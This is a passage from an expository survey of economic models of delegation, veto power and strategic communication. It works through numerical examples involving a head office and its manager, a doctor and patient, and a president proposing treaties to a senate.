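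Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that an uninformed superior does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. The second result is more surprising, because a veto seems to protect the superior without any drawback.

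### Losing control or losing information

Suppose the manager can only advise. She says "high" whether the true state is 0.60 or 0.90, and head office sets capacity at 0.733 both times. That is 0.133 too high in the first case and 0.167 too low in the second, although head office has corrected for her bias and its errors cancel out over all states. With full authority, she would choose 0.65 and 0.95, each 0.05 too high. Because losses grow with the square of the error, head office prefers a small error every time to large errors that cancel out.

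Head office's expected loss is the variance of the gap between outcome and state, plus the square of the average gap. The first term is the loss from poor information, and the second is the loss from the manager's bias.

| Arrangement at b = 0.05, s = 0.5 | Average gap | Variance of the gap | Head office's loss | Manager's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Talk with three messages | 0 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
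| Veto, Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium | 0.05 | 0.00017 | 0.00267 | 0.00017 |
| Full delegation | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The relative advantage of delegation over talk grows as the bias shrinks, because even a slightly biased manager has to speak in ranges to be credible but would, if given the decision, do almost exactly what head office would have done. For small b the loss from talk is close to b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves that loss, while the loss from delegation falls to a quarter. At b = 0.01 talk allows seven messages and leaves head office with a loss of 0.0033, which is 33 times the loss of 0.0001 under delegation.

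In the uniform and quadratic case, delegation is better than talk whenever talk conveys any information. The loss under delegation is b². With N ≥ 2 messages, the extra loss from unequal intervals, b²(N² − 1)/3, is already at least that large. Delegation is still better if the talk goes through a noisy channel, because the lowest possible loss is then b(1 − b)/3, which is above b² for every bias below 1/4.

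When b is 1/4 or more, plain talk conveys nothing, so a head office that doesn't delegate must choose uninformed, with an expected loss of 1/12. It should then delegate only if b² is below 1/12, or b below about 0.289. That threshold is the standard deviation of θ, so Dessein's phrase about conflict relative to uncertainty here means b relative to that standard deviation. If head office already knew the right capacity to within a range of 0.1, its expected loss from deciding alone would be only 0.0008. The loss from delegating to the same manager would still be 0.0025, so head office should keep the decision.

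Dessein also found that the superior should sometimes give authority to an intermediary. Suppose the manager's bias, b, is 0.25 and head office gives the decision to someone who wants 0.18 more than it does. The manager wants only 0.07 more than this person, so she can credibly distinguish three ranges when she advises him. Head office's loss is 0.0547, compared with 0.0625 if the manager decides herself. If the manager's bias is 1/6 or less, no such intermediary helps, because the harm from losing information when she advises him outweighs the benefit of reducing the bias.

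### What the right to refuse costs

Compared with full delegation, the veto changes outcomes only in states between 0.45 and 0.65. From 0.45 to 0.50, capacity stays at 0.50, whereas under full delegation the manager would raise it to as much as 0.55. This lowers head office's average loss over all states by 0.00008. From 0.50 to 0.60, the manager always proposes 0.60, which raises the average loss by the same amount. From 0.60 to 0.65, she proposes 0.70, which raises it by another 0.00017, the whole difference between the veto and full delegation in the table.

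The difference is small. At this bias, moving from talk to delegation gains head office about eighty times as much as then giving up the veto. Dessein used Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for his comparison because it was the most informative one then known, so Lubensky and Schmidbauer's later proof strengthens his result.

Giving up the veto may also be harder than keeping it. A manager with full authority who chooses 0.57 reveals that the state is 0.52, and head office would then prefer 0.50. It would be tempted to overrule her in favour of 0.50 whenever the state is between 0.45 and 0.55. If she expects this, she will propose 0.60 as before, even if the company's rules give her the decision. Full delegation therefore works only if head office can leave alone decisions it knows are slightly wrong.

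The veto becomes valuable when the manager's bias is large. At b = 0.3 and s = 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which head office refuses every request for more than 0.50. Head office still learns something, because when the manager knows that the state is below 0.2, she wants a capacity below 0.50 and proposes that capacity. The loss is 0.0687, compared with 0.0833 if head office decides alone and 0.09 under full delegation. At b = 0.5, the manager never wants less than the status quo, so capacity always stays at 0.50 and head office avoids the loss of 0.25 that it would have under full delegation.

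In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, the veto and full delegation are equally good at b = 1/4, the bias at which cheap talk stops conveying anything. In other equilibria, the veto becomes better than full delegation at a smaller bias. At b = 0.2, for example, head office could reject everything above 0.90 and reduce its loss to 0.0363, compared with 0.04 under full delegation. Such a ceiling is as hard to justify here as it was for the legislature.

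### Projects that should never start

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, the veto is better than full delegation for any feasible divergence of interests, provided that it stops the manager from carrying out some low-quality projects and that such projects are likely enough. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, describe the model as one in which the manager observes the state and proposes the size of an investment.

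A variant of the running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the status quo is no investment, s = 0, and the right investment θ is exactly zero with some probability q and otherwise uniform as before. With full authority, the manager invests 0.05 even in a worthless project. With a veto, head office can refuse a proposal of 0.05 because it suspects that the project is worthless. The smallest proposal it accepts is 0.10, which the manager makes whenever θ lies between 0 and 0.10. If the project is worthless, she wants 0.05, which is halfway between nothing and 0.10, so she is willing to propose nothing.

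Head office then loses nothing on worthless projects and 0.00275 on average on the rest. Its expected loss is (1 − q) × 0.00275, which is less than the 0.0025 it would lose under full delegation when q exceeds 1/11. In that case, the veto distorts the size of small worthwhile projects, but this loss is smaller than the loss it avoids by preventing worthless ones.

Marino and others attributed the disagreement with Dessein to Marino's lower status quo, but Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that the distribution of states determines whether the veto is better. With θ uniform and b = 0.05, a status quo of zero doesn't reverse Dessein's ranking in the most informative equilibrium, since keeping the veto leaves the head office worse off by 0.00258. At the kind of status quo Dessein used, the veto can be better under a different distribution.

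To show this, they keep Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium and move probability onto the interval in which the status quo stands, 0.45 to 0.50 in the running example. Within each interval the states remain equally likely. The manager knows the state when she proposes, so the new probabilities don't affect her incentives. Head office cares about the average state behind each proposal, which hasn't changed. The equilibrium therefore still holds, but head office now benefits from its veto more often.

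With the veto, the average squared gap is 0.00083 in the first interval, 0.00333 in the second (0.50 to 0.60) and 0.00583 in the third (0.60 to 0.65). Full delegation gives 0.0025 in all three. If the intervals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the veto is better when 2p₁ is greater than p₂ + 4p₃. With a uniform state, delegation is better because 2p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ + 4p₃ is 0.30. If the chance of the first interval rises from 5 per cent while all other states keep their relative odds, the veto becomes better at about 14 per cent, and at 50 per cent it reduces the loss to 0.0018.

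In that first interval, head office wants slightly less capacity than it has and the manager wants slightly more. A veto is therefore worth keeping over a manager who often asks for small increases when none is needed. It is not enough for the right capacity to be usually close to the present one, because if the added probability lay just above 0.50, the average state behind the proposal of 0.60 would fall below 0.55, head office would refuse it, and this equilibrium would no longer hold.

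Head office has another reason to keep some control when its manager doesn't bear a project's costs. Chiba and Leong (2023), in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, use the example of a city that asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a swimming pool. The adviser gains reputation if the chosen project succeeds but pays none of the building cost, so with full authority he would always build something. Full delegation is never best for the city in this case. The city could keep only a veto, or it could also keep the right to choose the other project. Which of these is better doesn't depend in a simple way on how differently the two sides value the projects.

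### Yes-or-no decisions

Dessein's case for delegation depends on head office being able to adjust the manager's advice, which makes her messages coarse. But many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a bank grants a mortgage, and leave no room for adjustment. Garfagnini and colleagues study such choices and find that whenever talk is informative, it leads to the same decisions as full delegation.

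Suppose a project is good with probability 0.4. Head office gains 1 from accepting a good project, loses 1 from accepting a bad one and gets nothing if it refuses. Without advice it refuses, since accepting would lose 0.2 on average. The manager's payoffs are the same, except that she gains an extra 0.5 when a good project is accepted. She sees a score x between 0 and 1, and high scores are more common among good projects. In the linear version of the model, the density of scores is 2x for good projects and 2(1 − x) for bad ones. If head office saw the score itself, it would accept any project scoring at least 0.6, while the manager would accept any scoring at least 0.5.

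She recommends exactly the projects she would accept with full authority. Head office would turn down those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, but it hears only "accept" and can't pick them out. Two thirds of the projects she recommends are good, so it follows her advice. Its average gain is 0.15, compared with 0.16 if it saw the scores and nothing if it decided alone. Delegation would give it the same 0.15, and a veto would make no difference because head office follows every recommendation.

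Talk and delegation stop being equivalent when the manager's bias is too large. With these numbers, a manager whose extra reward exceeds 5 would recommend so many bad projects that head office does better to ignore her. It can do so only if it has kept the final decision, and it then avoids the losses that delegation would cause. In Dessein's model, too, full delegation is worse than an uninformed choice when interests differ enough. At smaller biases, however, his reason for giving up authority does not apply to a yes-or-no choice.

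Garfagnini and colleagues also let head office have its own evidence. Talk is then strictly better than delegation, even if head office delegates only when its evidence is inconclusive. Talk is also better than a rule that both sides must vote for a project for it to go ahead. Under that rule, the manager's vote matters only when head office's evidence has led it to vote in favour too, so she can be less careful about approving a project.

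### A manager who chooses what to study

In the models so far, the manager knows the state, or has evidence about it, from the start. Gilligan and Krehbiel had already shown that authority can encourage an expert to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, show that it can also lead her to learn the wrong things. In their model, the best action for head office and the best action for the manager are separate but positively correlated unknowns, and both sides agree on the status quo until new information arrives. The manager can study either unknown as precisely as she likes at no cost. Head office sees what she studies, for instance from the files she requests, but not what she finds.

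With full authority, the division manager learns everything about her own best action, takes it, and ignores head office's best action. If each unknown has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, head office loses 1 by keeping the status quo and 0.4 by delegating.

If head office keeps the decision and the manager still studies the same thing, it discounts her advice and her reports become coarse. Head office's loss is then 0.467, compared with 0.4 under delegation, so delegation would be better, as in Dessein's model. But the manager can avoid this by studying head office's best action thoroughly and her own only roughly. She can choose the mix so that her best estimate of the action she wants is also the best estimate of the action head office wants. She then has no reason to distort her report, and head office acts on it as it stands, which reduces its loss to 0.2.

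With information of this kind, cheap talk is better for head office than delegation at every positive correlation below 1. If the manager always studied only her own best action, delegation would be better when the correlation exceeded 2/3. Head office therefore gains from keeping authority by changing what the manager learns.

The result holds only if the manager loses a lot when head office discounts her advice. The main model gives the unknowns a Laplace distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does. The manager's own loss is then 0.2 whether she studies only her best action or the mix, so Deimen and Szalay have to assume that she chooses what is better for head office. If extreme values are even more likely, she strictly prefers the mix. With a uniform distribution, she can convey three quarters of what she knows by saying only whether to go up or down. She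 then loses little when her advice is discounted, so she studies only her best action.

Before the manager starts work, head office must also decide who has authority. If it waits to see what she has studied and the correlation is above 2/3, it will delegate to her regardless of what she has learned. She foresees this and studies only her own best action. Head office must be able to see what she studies, since otherwise she has no reason to change her choice of topic. These conditions fit an in-house analyst better than the manager of a distant division whose daily work head office rarely sees.

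### Advice that head office cannot correct

Aybas and Callander remove the loss of information differently, by linking actions to outcomes through a random path in their complex environment. A short calculation shows how random the path must be for head office to follow the manager's exact advice.

Suppose head office wants an outcome of 0 and the manager wants 0.05. Each unit of action lowers the outcome by one unit on average and adds v to its variance. The manager recommends the first action that produces 0.05. If head office goes further by x, the expected outcome is 0.05 − x and its variance is vx, so the expected loss is (0.05 − x)² + vx. When v is 0.2, this is higher for every positive x than the loss of 0.0025 from following the recommendation, so head office follows it even though it knows that a better action exists. When v is 0.04, going 0.03 further reduces the loss to 0.0016.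 A manager who expects this will change her recommendation, and the equilibrium breaks down. With an unlimited range of actions, the advice holds if the bias is no more than half the ratio of variance to average slope.

The equilibrium can exist with larger biases if the range of actions is limited. The manager's favourite outcome may then be out of reach, so she recommends the action that comes closest, which is also the best one for head office. Head office doesn't know whether her favourite outcome is out of reach, but the possibility makes it more willing to accept her advice. The equilibrium exists if the range is small enough and head office prefers the manager's favourite outcome to the status quo.

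Head office gets the outcome the manager wants whether it delegates or only asks for advice. With an unlimited range of actions, its loss is b² in both cases, so it gains nothing by delegating. Aybas and Callander suggest that a decision-maker in a complex environment would want institutions that reduce the expert's influence, the reverse of what Gilligan and Krehbiel recommended for legislatures. They do not say how to design such institutions. In the example with v = 0.2, a veto alone would not reduce this manager's influence, because head office already accepts her recommendation when it is free to choose any action.

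## Choosing the fallback: designed defaults and the patient who refuses treatment

When Dessein ranked full delegation above the veto, he took the fallback as given. A head office can often choose the fallback in advance, for example by writing into the annual budget the capacity a division will get if the two sides fail to agree. With the right fallback, a veto is better for head office than full delegation even when the manager's bias is small. A patient can't choose the fallback, and the doctor knows that he will get no treatment if he refuses the one offered.

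### A cap on what the manager can choose

Suppose head office can list the permitted capacities and commit to accepting whichever one the manager picks. Since she always wants 0.05 too much, it makes sense to remove the highest capacities from the list. Under a cap of c, she picks θ + b when this is below c, and c in all higher states. The cap therefore binds in states from c − b to 1, and head office wants the cap to equal the average state in that range, which is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting the two equal gives c = 1 − b, or 0.95 for this manager.

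In states above 0.90 she now takes 0.95, so capacity runs from 0.05 above the state to 0.05 below it. Under full delegation it would always be 0.05 above. The average squared gap in these states is therefore b²/3 instead of b². These states make up a fraction 2b of the total, so head office's loss falls by 4b³/3, from 0.0025 to 0.00233.

Removing any other capacities from the list would hurt both sides. If head office banned capacities between 0.50 and 0.60, a manager who wanted 0.53 would choose 0.50 and one who wanted 0.57 would choose 0.60. Average capacity would stay the same but would match the state less closely, adding 0.00008 to each side's loss. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out the best list for more general preferences and find that it is a single unbroken range when the two sides' interests are close enough.

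If the manager has to pay to learn the state, *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) finds that the best list keeps its cap but also leaves out a range around the choice she would make without learning it. For a manager with a bias of 0.05, that choice is 0.55. Removing it makes staying ignorant worse for her, so she has a stronger reason to learn. Under certain conditions on the cost of learning, head office even prefers a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one.

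### A default that does the work of the cap

A binding list, like full delegation, works only if head office doesn't overturn choices it knows are slightly wrong. Mylovanov (2008), in *Veto-based delegation*, showed that head office can get the same result while keeping the right to refuse any proposal, if it sets the right default. Here that default is the top of the list, 0.95.

Suppose the state is 0.52 and the manager proposes 0.57. Head office would prefer 0.52, but it accepts because its only alternative is 0.95, which is further away. It accepts every other proposal below 0.95 for the same reason. In states above 0.90 the manager wants more than 0.95, but head office refuses, even if it believes her request is honest. For example, an honest request for 1.03 would mean that the state is 0.98, which is closer to 0.95 than to 1.03. She therefore settles for 0.95, and head office's loss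 is 0.00233, the same as with the cap. Unlike the legislature's ceiling at the same level, this limit does not depend on an odd belief.

The best default is near the maximum, even though head office would choose 0.5 if it had to decide alone. A default of 0.5 tempts head office to refuse proposals in the middle of the range, and the manager distorts her proposals to avoid refusal. With a default of 0.95, head office is tempted to refuse only in the high states, where it gains from holding her back. The best default becomes more extreme as interests converge. For a bias of 0.01 it is 0.99, because head office can trust this manager over a wider range.

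No other default reproduces the cap exactly. With a default of 0.97, a manager in state 0.92 can get her preferred outcome by making a proposal that is sure to be refused. With a default of 0.93, head office would refuse an honest proposal of 0.95, because the state behind it is 0.90. But small errors in the default do little harm, since with either of these values there is an equilibrium in which head office loses less than 0.0024, which is still better than full delegation.

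Mylovanov calls the general result the veto-power principle. The working paper, Mylovanov (2005), states it for every outcome that head office could get by binding itself to a list, with one end of the list as the default. The same method reproduces any outcome of cheap talk. Head office can accept only 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733, the answers it would give to the manager's three words, and make one of them the default. So if head office can choose the default, its best equilibrium with a veto is at least as good as its best with talk.

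The principle requires that the expert not want more than the decision-maker in low states and less in high ones. An expert who wants θ/2 + 1/4 fails this condition because she leans towards the middle. Suppose the list for this expert runs from 1/3 to 2/3 and the default is 2/3. If she proposes 0.65, she reveals that the state is 0.80, and the decision-maker refuses because 2/3 is closer. A default of 1/3 fails in the same way when the state is low. Mylovanov points out that nobody would choose this list anyway. The decision-maker does best by giving such an expert full freedom, and a default of 1/2 achieves that.

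Head office still has to commit to fixing the default in advance and to having almost no other power after it refuses. If it could also impose 0.60, it would overrule every proposal between 0.60 and 0.65, and the manager would stop making those proposals honestly. The arrangement would also fail if head office refused 0.57 and then reopened the budget to order 0.52.

Legislatures sometimes write the default themselves. Mylovanov's example is a 2006 appropriations act that gave the US Department of Homeland Security $340 million for a visitor-tracking system but held back $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan. If they refused, the department would have $180 million. Setting a default is simpler than listing everything an agency may do. When the Supreme Court struck down Congress's veto over agency decisions in 1983, Justice White wrote in dissent that Congress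 would now have to either write laws covering endless special circumstances or hand its lawmaking to the agencies.

A veto can also protect an organisation from its own experts. Under American law, an organisation may be liable for what its agent does without authority if outsiders could reasonably think the agent was authorised. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers lost such a case over an unofficial opinion that helped put a manufacturer out of business. It then required someone who had not worked on an opinion to approve it before release. A list of permitted opinions would not have given the same protection.

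### Other equilibria with the same default

The veto's weakness is that the same default allows other equilibria. In one of them, head office refuses everything because it reads any proposal as a sign that the state is 0.95. Capacity is then 0.95 in every state. Because this default is extreme, head office loses 0.286, more than three times what it would lose by choosing 0.5 without advice.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that, in the uniform case, Mylovanov's equilibrium is better for both the manager and head office than any other equilibrium with this default. In all of these equilibria, capacity is 0.95 when the state is above 0.90. Below 0.90, Mylovanov's equilibrium gives the manager exactly the capacity she wants. The others convey less information and, on average, bring capacity no closer to what head office wants.

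That argument is stronger than the similar one for cheap talk, where a manager who has learned that the state is low may want a coarser language. With a default of 0.95, by contrast, no other equilibrium gives her more in any state. The equilibrium in which head office refuses everything also requires an implausible belief. To refuse 0.55, head office has to think the request came from a manager who wants 1.00.

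The two sides can also write down what they expect. Mylovanov cites NASA and Congress, which documented how they expected the agency to carry out the law that funded it. Where head office can't fix a default, its interest in future dealings may hold it to a cap. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a long-lived principal who faces a series of short-lived agents. They find that when the agents' bias is small, a cap is best under almost all distributions of the state.

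### An adviser who always wants more

A cap gets no information out of an adviser who wants the highest action whatever the state, because she would choose the cap every time. Hu and Lei's *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* instead uses a chance of refusal announced in advance, as already described for very biased committees. In their example, a policymaker can keep the status quo or adopt a mild or an aggressive policy. Each new policy suits one of two equally likely states. He gains 1 from a suitable policy, loses 3 from an unsuitable one and gets 0 from the status quo. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo, regardless of the state.

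Without advice, the policymaker does best to keep the status quo. But suppose he announces that he will always accept the mild policy and will accept the aggressive one half the time. The adviser then expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal, so she has no reason to lie. If she proposes the suitable policy each time, he gains 0.75 on average, compared with 1 if he knew the state himself.

Hu and Lei prove that a rule of this form is the best possible rule if the policymaker is more risk-averse than the adviser over the options other than the status quo. To keep the adviser honest, the policymaker has to make high proposals less attractive to her. He could do this with a chance of refusal or with a lottery over several new policies. If he is more risk-averse than she is, the lottery is worse for him than a chance of refusal that has the same effect on her. In the main model of their 2022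 version, the adviser is risk-neutral, and the 2025 journal version gives the broader condition.

The result can fail if the adviser is more risk-averse than the policymaker. In Hu and Lei's counterexample, the policymaker's loss is the distance from the state, while the adviser's is the squared distance from the highest policy. When she reports a state, he draws a policy from a lottery whose outcomes all lie below that state, with an average just under it. He cares only about the average distance, so he can spread the outcomes widely without increasing his expected loss. She dislikes the spread, so he can adjust it until she is indifferent between all reports, and he gets almost exactly what he wants without refusing anything.

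With a continuous range of states, the policymaker refuses only when the state is above a threshold. Suppose the state θ is uniform, and the adviser's payoff is the policy itself, or 0 under the status quo. The policymaker's loss is the squared distance between the state and any new policy, or 0.1 under the status quo. By Hu and Lei's formulas, the adviser proposes 0.32 in all states below 0.45, and he always accepts. In higher states she proposes more and he refuses more often. She proposes 0.62 when the state is 0.7, and he refuses just under half the time. She proposes 0.95 when the state is 1, and he refuses about two thirds of the time. These proposals are a little below the state because a slightly lower policy adds almost nothing to his loss and allows him to refuse less often. His expected loss is 0.039, compared with 0.083 if he chose 0.5 without advice.

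Random refusal does the decision-maker more harm than good if the state is usually high. With the same payoffs and an average state above about 0.95, he should adopt the policy that matches the average state and give the adviser no say. This goes against a common finding in political economy that closer allies should get more discretion, since the two would already agree on a high policy most of the time.

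The policymaker needs a stronger power to commit than Mylovanov's head office does, because half the time he has to refuse an aggressive policy he knows is right. Mylovanov's principle doesn't cover random rules of this kind, because a decision-maker who chooses after hearing the proposal would generally rather take the better option than toss a coin.

### When refusing means no treatment

Lubensky and Schmidbauer's later version, *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto Games* (2017), applies the veto to medicine. The state θ is now the severity of an illness, and the action is the amount of treatment. Doctor and patient agree that treatment should match severity, but the doctor earns a margin on each unit and therefore wants θ + b. The patient can't prescribe for himself, so his fallback is no treatment (s = 0). Under Mylovanov's remedy, anyone who refused a prescription would get a treatment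 of 0.95, close to the heaviest possible.

Suppose b = 0.05 and the patient pays nothing at the point of treatment. If he is perfectly healthy, the doctor wants to give him 0.05, but he would refuse if that prescription revealed that he was healthy. If she instead prescribes 0.05 for every severity from 0 to 0.05, the average severity is 0.025. This is halfway between no treatment and the prescribed amount, so he is just willing to accept.

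At a severity of 0.05 the doctor wants 0.10, so she is indifferent between treatments of 0.05 and 0.15. The next treatment is 0.15, which she prescribes for severities from 0.05 to 0.10. The average severity is then 0.075, halfway between the treatment and nothing, so the patient again accepts. At a severity of 0.10 the doctor wants exactly 0.15, and from there on she can prescribe her favourite treatment at every severity.

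Everyone gets treatment in this equilibrium, including perfectly healthy patients. Treatment is 0.05 too high on average, as it would be if the doctor had full authority. The two pools add a variance of 2b³/3, or 0.00008, which brings the average squared gap between treatment and severity to 0.00258. Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that no equilibrium is more informative.

Now suppose the patient pays 0.02 for each unit of treatment. He wants θ − 0.02, so the treatment levels he and the doctor want are 0.07 apart, and the most informative equilibrium changes.

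| Patient's cost per unit | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0 | above 0.10 | θ + 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 | none |
| 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | above 0.23 | θ + 0.05 |

The same two checks explain the new figures. At a severity of 0.02 the doctor wants 0.07, halfway between nothing and 0.14. The severities that lead to a treatment of 0.14 average 0.09, so the patient wants 0.07 on average and is just willing to accept the treatment. At 0.16 the doctor wants 0.21, halfway between 0.14 and 0.28. At 0.23 she wants exactly 0.28.

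The doctor now exaggerates some illnesses and plays down others. Patients with severities of 0.03 and 0.15 both get a treatment level of 0.14, although the doctor would have preferred only 0.08 for the first and 0.20 for the second. The variance of the gap is 0.000414, about five times what it was when the patient paid nothing. An equilibrium in which everyone gets some treatment still exists, but at this cost patients learn less from the doctor's advice.

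Health economists often assume that patients accept whatever the doctor orders, which amounts to full delegation. Studies of doctors' financial incentives that make this assumption count the excess treatment but miss the loss of information. In this example, the lost information accounts for between 7 and 8 per cent of the patient's total loss. Lubensky and Schmidbauer put the maximum share at roughly a quarter, which makes overtreatment the larger harm. This corrects the 2016 version of their paper, which said that the loss from missing information could exceed the loss from overtreatment.

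### Insurance and the doctor's honesty

If the doctor is less exact because treatment costs the patient money, insurance should make her more exact. In Lubensky and Schmidbauer's argument, an insurer covers some or all of the patient's payments in return for an upfront premium equal to the average amount it covers. The doctor's margin can't exceed the full price, so the 0.02 in the example must be the patient's share, such as a fifth of a price of 0.10. Full insurance reduces that share to zero and moves the patient from the lower half of the table to the upper half.

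The information loss then falls by four fifths, and the average squared gap between treatment and severity falls from 0.00304 to 0.00258. Average treatment hardly changes, going from 0.05125 above average severity to 0.05 above it, so the premium does not cost the patient more than he saves. Even a patient who doesn't mind risk would want this insurance. The doctor is also better off, since treatment fits the illness better and she loses very little income.

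In this model, insurance has almost no effect on the average amount of treatment, despite the usual worry that patients who pay less will use more. The insured patient does want more treatment, but he can only accept or refuse what the doctor prescribes. His cost affects how much she has to distort her prescriptions to get them accepted, and she distorts them upward about as often as downward. Lubensky and Schmidbauer cite several studies in which patients' payments had a rather muted effect on how much treatment they received. That fits their model better than a strong effect would, although the model predicts almost no effect.

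Raising the doctor's margin, by contrast, hurts the patient, because the doctor prescribes more and her prescriptions become less informative. This is a reason to pay doctors a fixed fee per patient, which leaves little or no margin on each extra unit of treatment. Lubensky and Schmidbauer also use the model to explain a finding that higher fees did not lead to more preventive care. The mildest cases go untreated because the patient would refuse, and a higher margin doesn't change that. In the example with a cost of 0.02, this explanation holds only up to a margin of about 0.08. Above that, the equilibrium in which everyone gets some treatment becomes the more informative one.

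The insurance result assumes that the patient sees one doctor, the number of visits is fixed, the premium is fair, and the doctor and patient play the most informative equilibrium. Its most important assumption is that the doctor weighs the patient's illness against her own margin and never considers his bill. A real doctor may hold back when the patient is paying but not when an insurer is, in which case insurance would increase her bias. In the example, a rise in the bias from 0.05 to about 0.054 would cancel the whole improvement in how well treatment fits.

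In a laboratory experiment by Huck, Lünser and colleagues (2014), *Medical Insurance and Free Choice of Physician Shape Patient Overtreatment*, some participants played physicians who knew the right treatment, and others played patients who did not. When patients had insurance, they consulted physicians more often and physicians overtreated more often. Overtreatment fell when patients could choose between physicians and see how many patients each one had.

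## A treaty the senate cannot judge: why good proposals are refused

In 1919 the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated with foreign governments without consulting the senators. Article X committed member countries to come to one another's aid. Critics suspected that its real purpose was to shift authority from Congress to the president. Wilson insisted that the obligation was moral and not legal, but he refused to rewrite the text, which deepened the suspicion. Henry Cabot Lodge complained in his speech against ratification that the treaty's drafters were working "by indirection and the use of nebulous phrases".

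*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) begins with this episode because the senators were asking why Wilson had chosen this particular text. In the earlier cases, the veto holder could understand the proposal. A chamber sees the subsidy in the bill and a patient sees the dose, and each can infer the state from that number. A senate that can't tell what a clause will do can't make that inference. It knows only that the president picked this treaty from those he could have had, and that he may have done so for his own benefit.

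The episode illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because senators also objected to the substance of the treaty, and nobody knows how they would have voted on the same text from a president they trusted.

### A president with eight treaties

In the model, a proposer privately knows which policies are feasible and proposes one. The responder approves it or keeps the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. With probability λ the responder can judge the proposal, meaning she sees what it is worth to each side. Otherwise she sees only that there is a proposal. The proposer doesn't know whether the responder can judge it.

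In Ali and colleagues' worked example, retold here with a president and a senate, each feasible treaty is worth x to the president and 2 − x to the senate. The values of x are drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are common and large ones rare. About 86 per cent of treaties have an x below 2 and benefit both sides, and the rest benefit only the president. On average, a treaty is worth 1 to each side, so the senate would approve one drawn at random without reading it.

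If the senate can never judge a treaty, the president proposes the one with the highest x. The highest x among K treaties averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three treaties and 2.08 for four. The senate therefore gains 0.17 on average by approving when he has three treaties and loses 0.08 when he has four. When he has four or more, it refuses whatever he proposes, even though he almost certainly has a treaty that would benefit both. If the senate could always judge, extra treaties would only help, because they make it more likely that at least one is good for both sides.

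In an intermediate case, the president has eight possible treaties and the senate has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the one he proposes (λ = 1/4). The president cherry-picks if he proposes his favourite treaty even though it harms the senate, and moderates if he proposes the one he likes best among those that benefit both. In about 31 per cent of cases his favourite also benefits the senate, so he doesn't have to choose between the two.

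### Why the senate has to be unpredictable

If the senate always approved treaties it couldn't judge, a moderate treaty would be certain to pass and a cherry-picked one would pass three times in four. The president would cherry-pick whenever his favourite was worth more than 4/3 as much to him as the moderate treaty, which happens about 62 per cent of the time. Approving treaties it couldn't judge would then leave the senate about 0.7 worse off on average, so it should refuse them.

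Always refusing doesn't work either, because cherry-picking would then never succeed and the president would always moderate. A moderate treaty is worth 0.53 to the senate on average, so a senate that knew it was getting one should approve it.

In equilibrium, therefore, the senate approves treaties it can't judge only some of the time, with probability α. A cherry-picked treaty passes with probability (1 − λ)α and a moderate one with probability λ + (1 − λ)α. With λ = 1/4, the president cherry-picks only if his favourite is worth more than 1 + 1/(3α) times as much to him as the moderate treaty, a threshold that rises as α falls. The senate is willing to approve some treaties it can't judge and refuse others only if approving them gains it nothing on average, which happens when α is about 0.17. The president then cherry-picks only if his favourite is worth more than about three times as much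 to him as the moderate treaty.

He does so in 16 per cent of cases and proposes a treaty that benefits both in the other 84 per cent, but only 34 per cent of proposals pass. The senate approves every good treaty it can judge and about one in six of those it can't judge. Approving more often would be a mistake, because the president would respond by cherry-picking more. The argument requires only that the president can't count on approval, so it doesn't matter that a real senate doesn't decide at random.

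Ali and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique, except in cases that have probability zero. That makes the result firmer than those for legislative committees, where the ranking of the rules depended on which equilibrium people played.

| Eight treaties, λ = 1/4 | President's payoff | Senate's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| President bound to moderate | 1.47 | 0.53 |
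| Treaty drawn at random | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Senate bound to refuse what it can't judge | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Every treaty in the example is worth 2 to the two sides together, so they lose 2 whenever the senate refuses one. If the president could commit to moderation, the senate would approve every treaty and his own payoff would more than double. His freedom to choose the treaty lowers his payoff because the senate knows he has it. He would gain about 55 per cent even by letting someone pick the treaty at random.

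The president's best binding promise would be to moderate only partly, including some treaties that harm the senate but stopping just short of the point where a senate that can't judge would refuse. The senate gains a little by binding itself to refuse whatever it can't judge, since the president then always moderates. It might do better by also refusing some treaties that benefit it only slightly, to push him towards better ones, but asking for more also makes cherry-picking more tempting.

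Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study this second kind of toughness for a head office that can judge every project it sees but doesn't know which ones the division has kept back. They look for the rule that minimises head office's largest possible loss compared with choosing its favourite available project. When the division may propose only one project, head office always approves it if it is good enough. Otherwise it approves with a probability that falls as the project becomes more attractive to the division. As in Hu and Lei's rule for an adviser who always wants more, the risk of refusal keeps the division from simply proposing what suits it best.

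### When the choice is very wide

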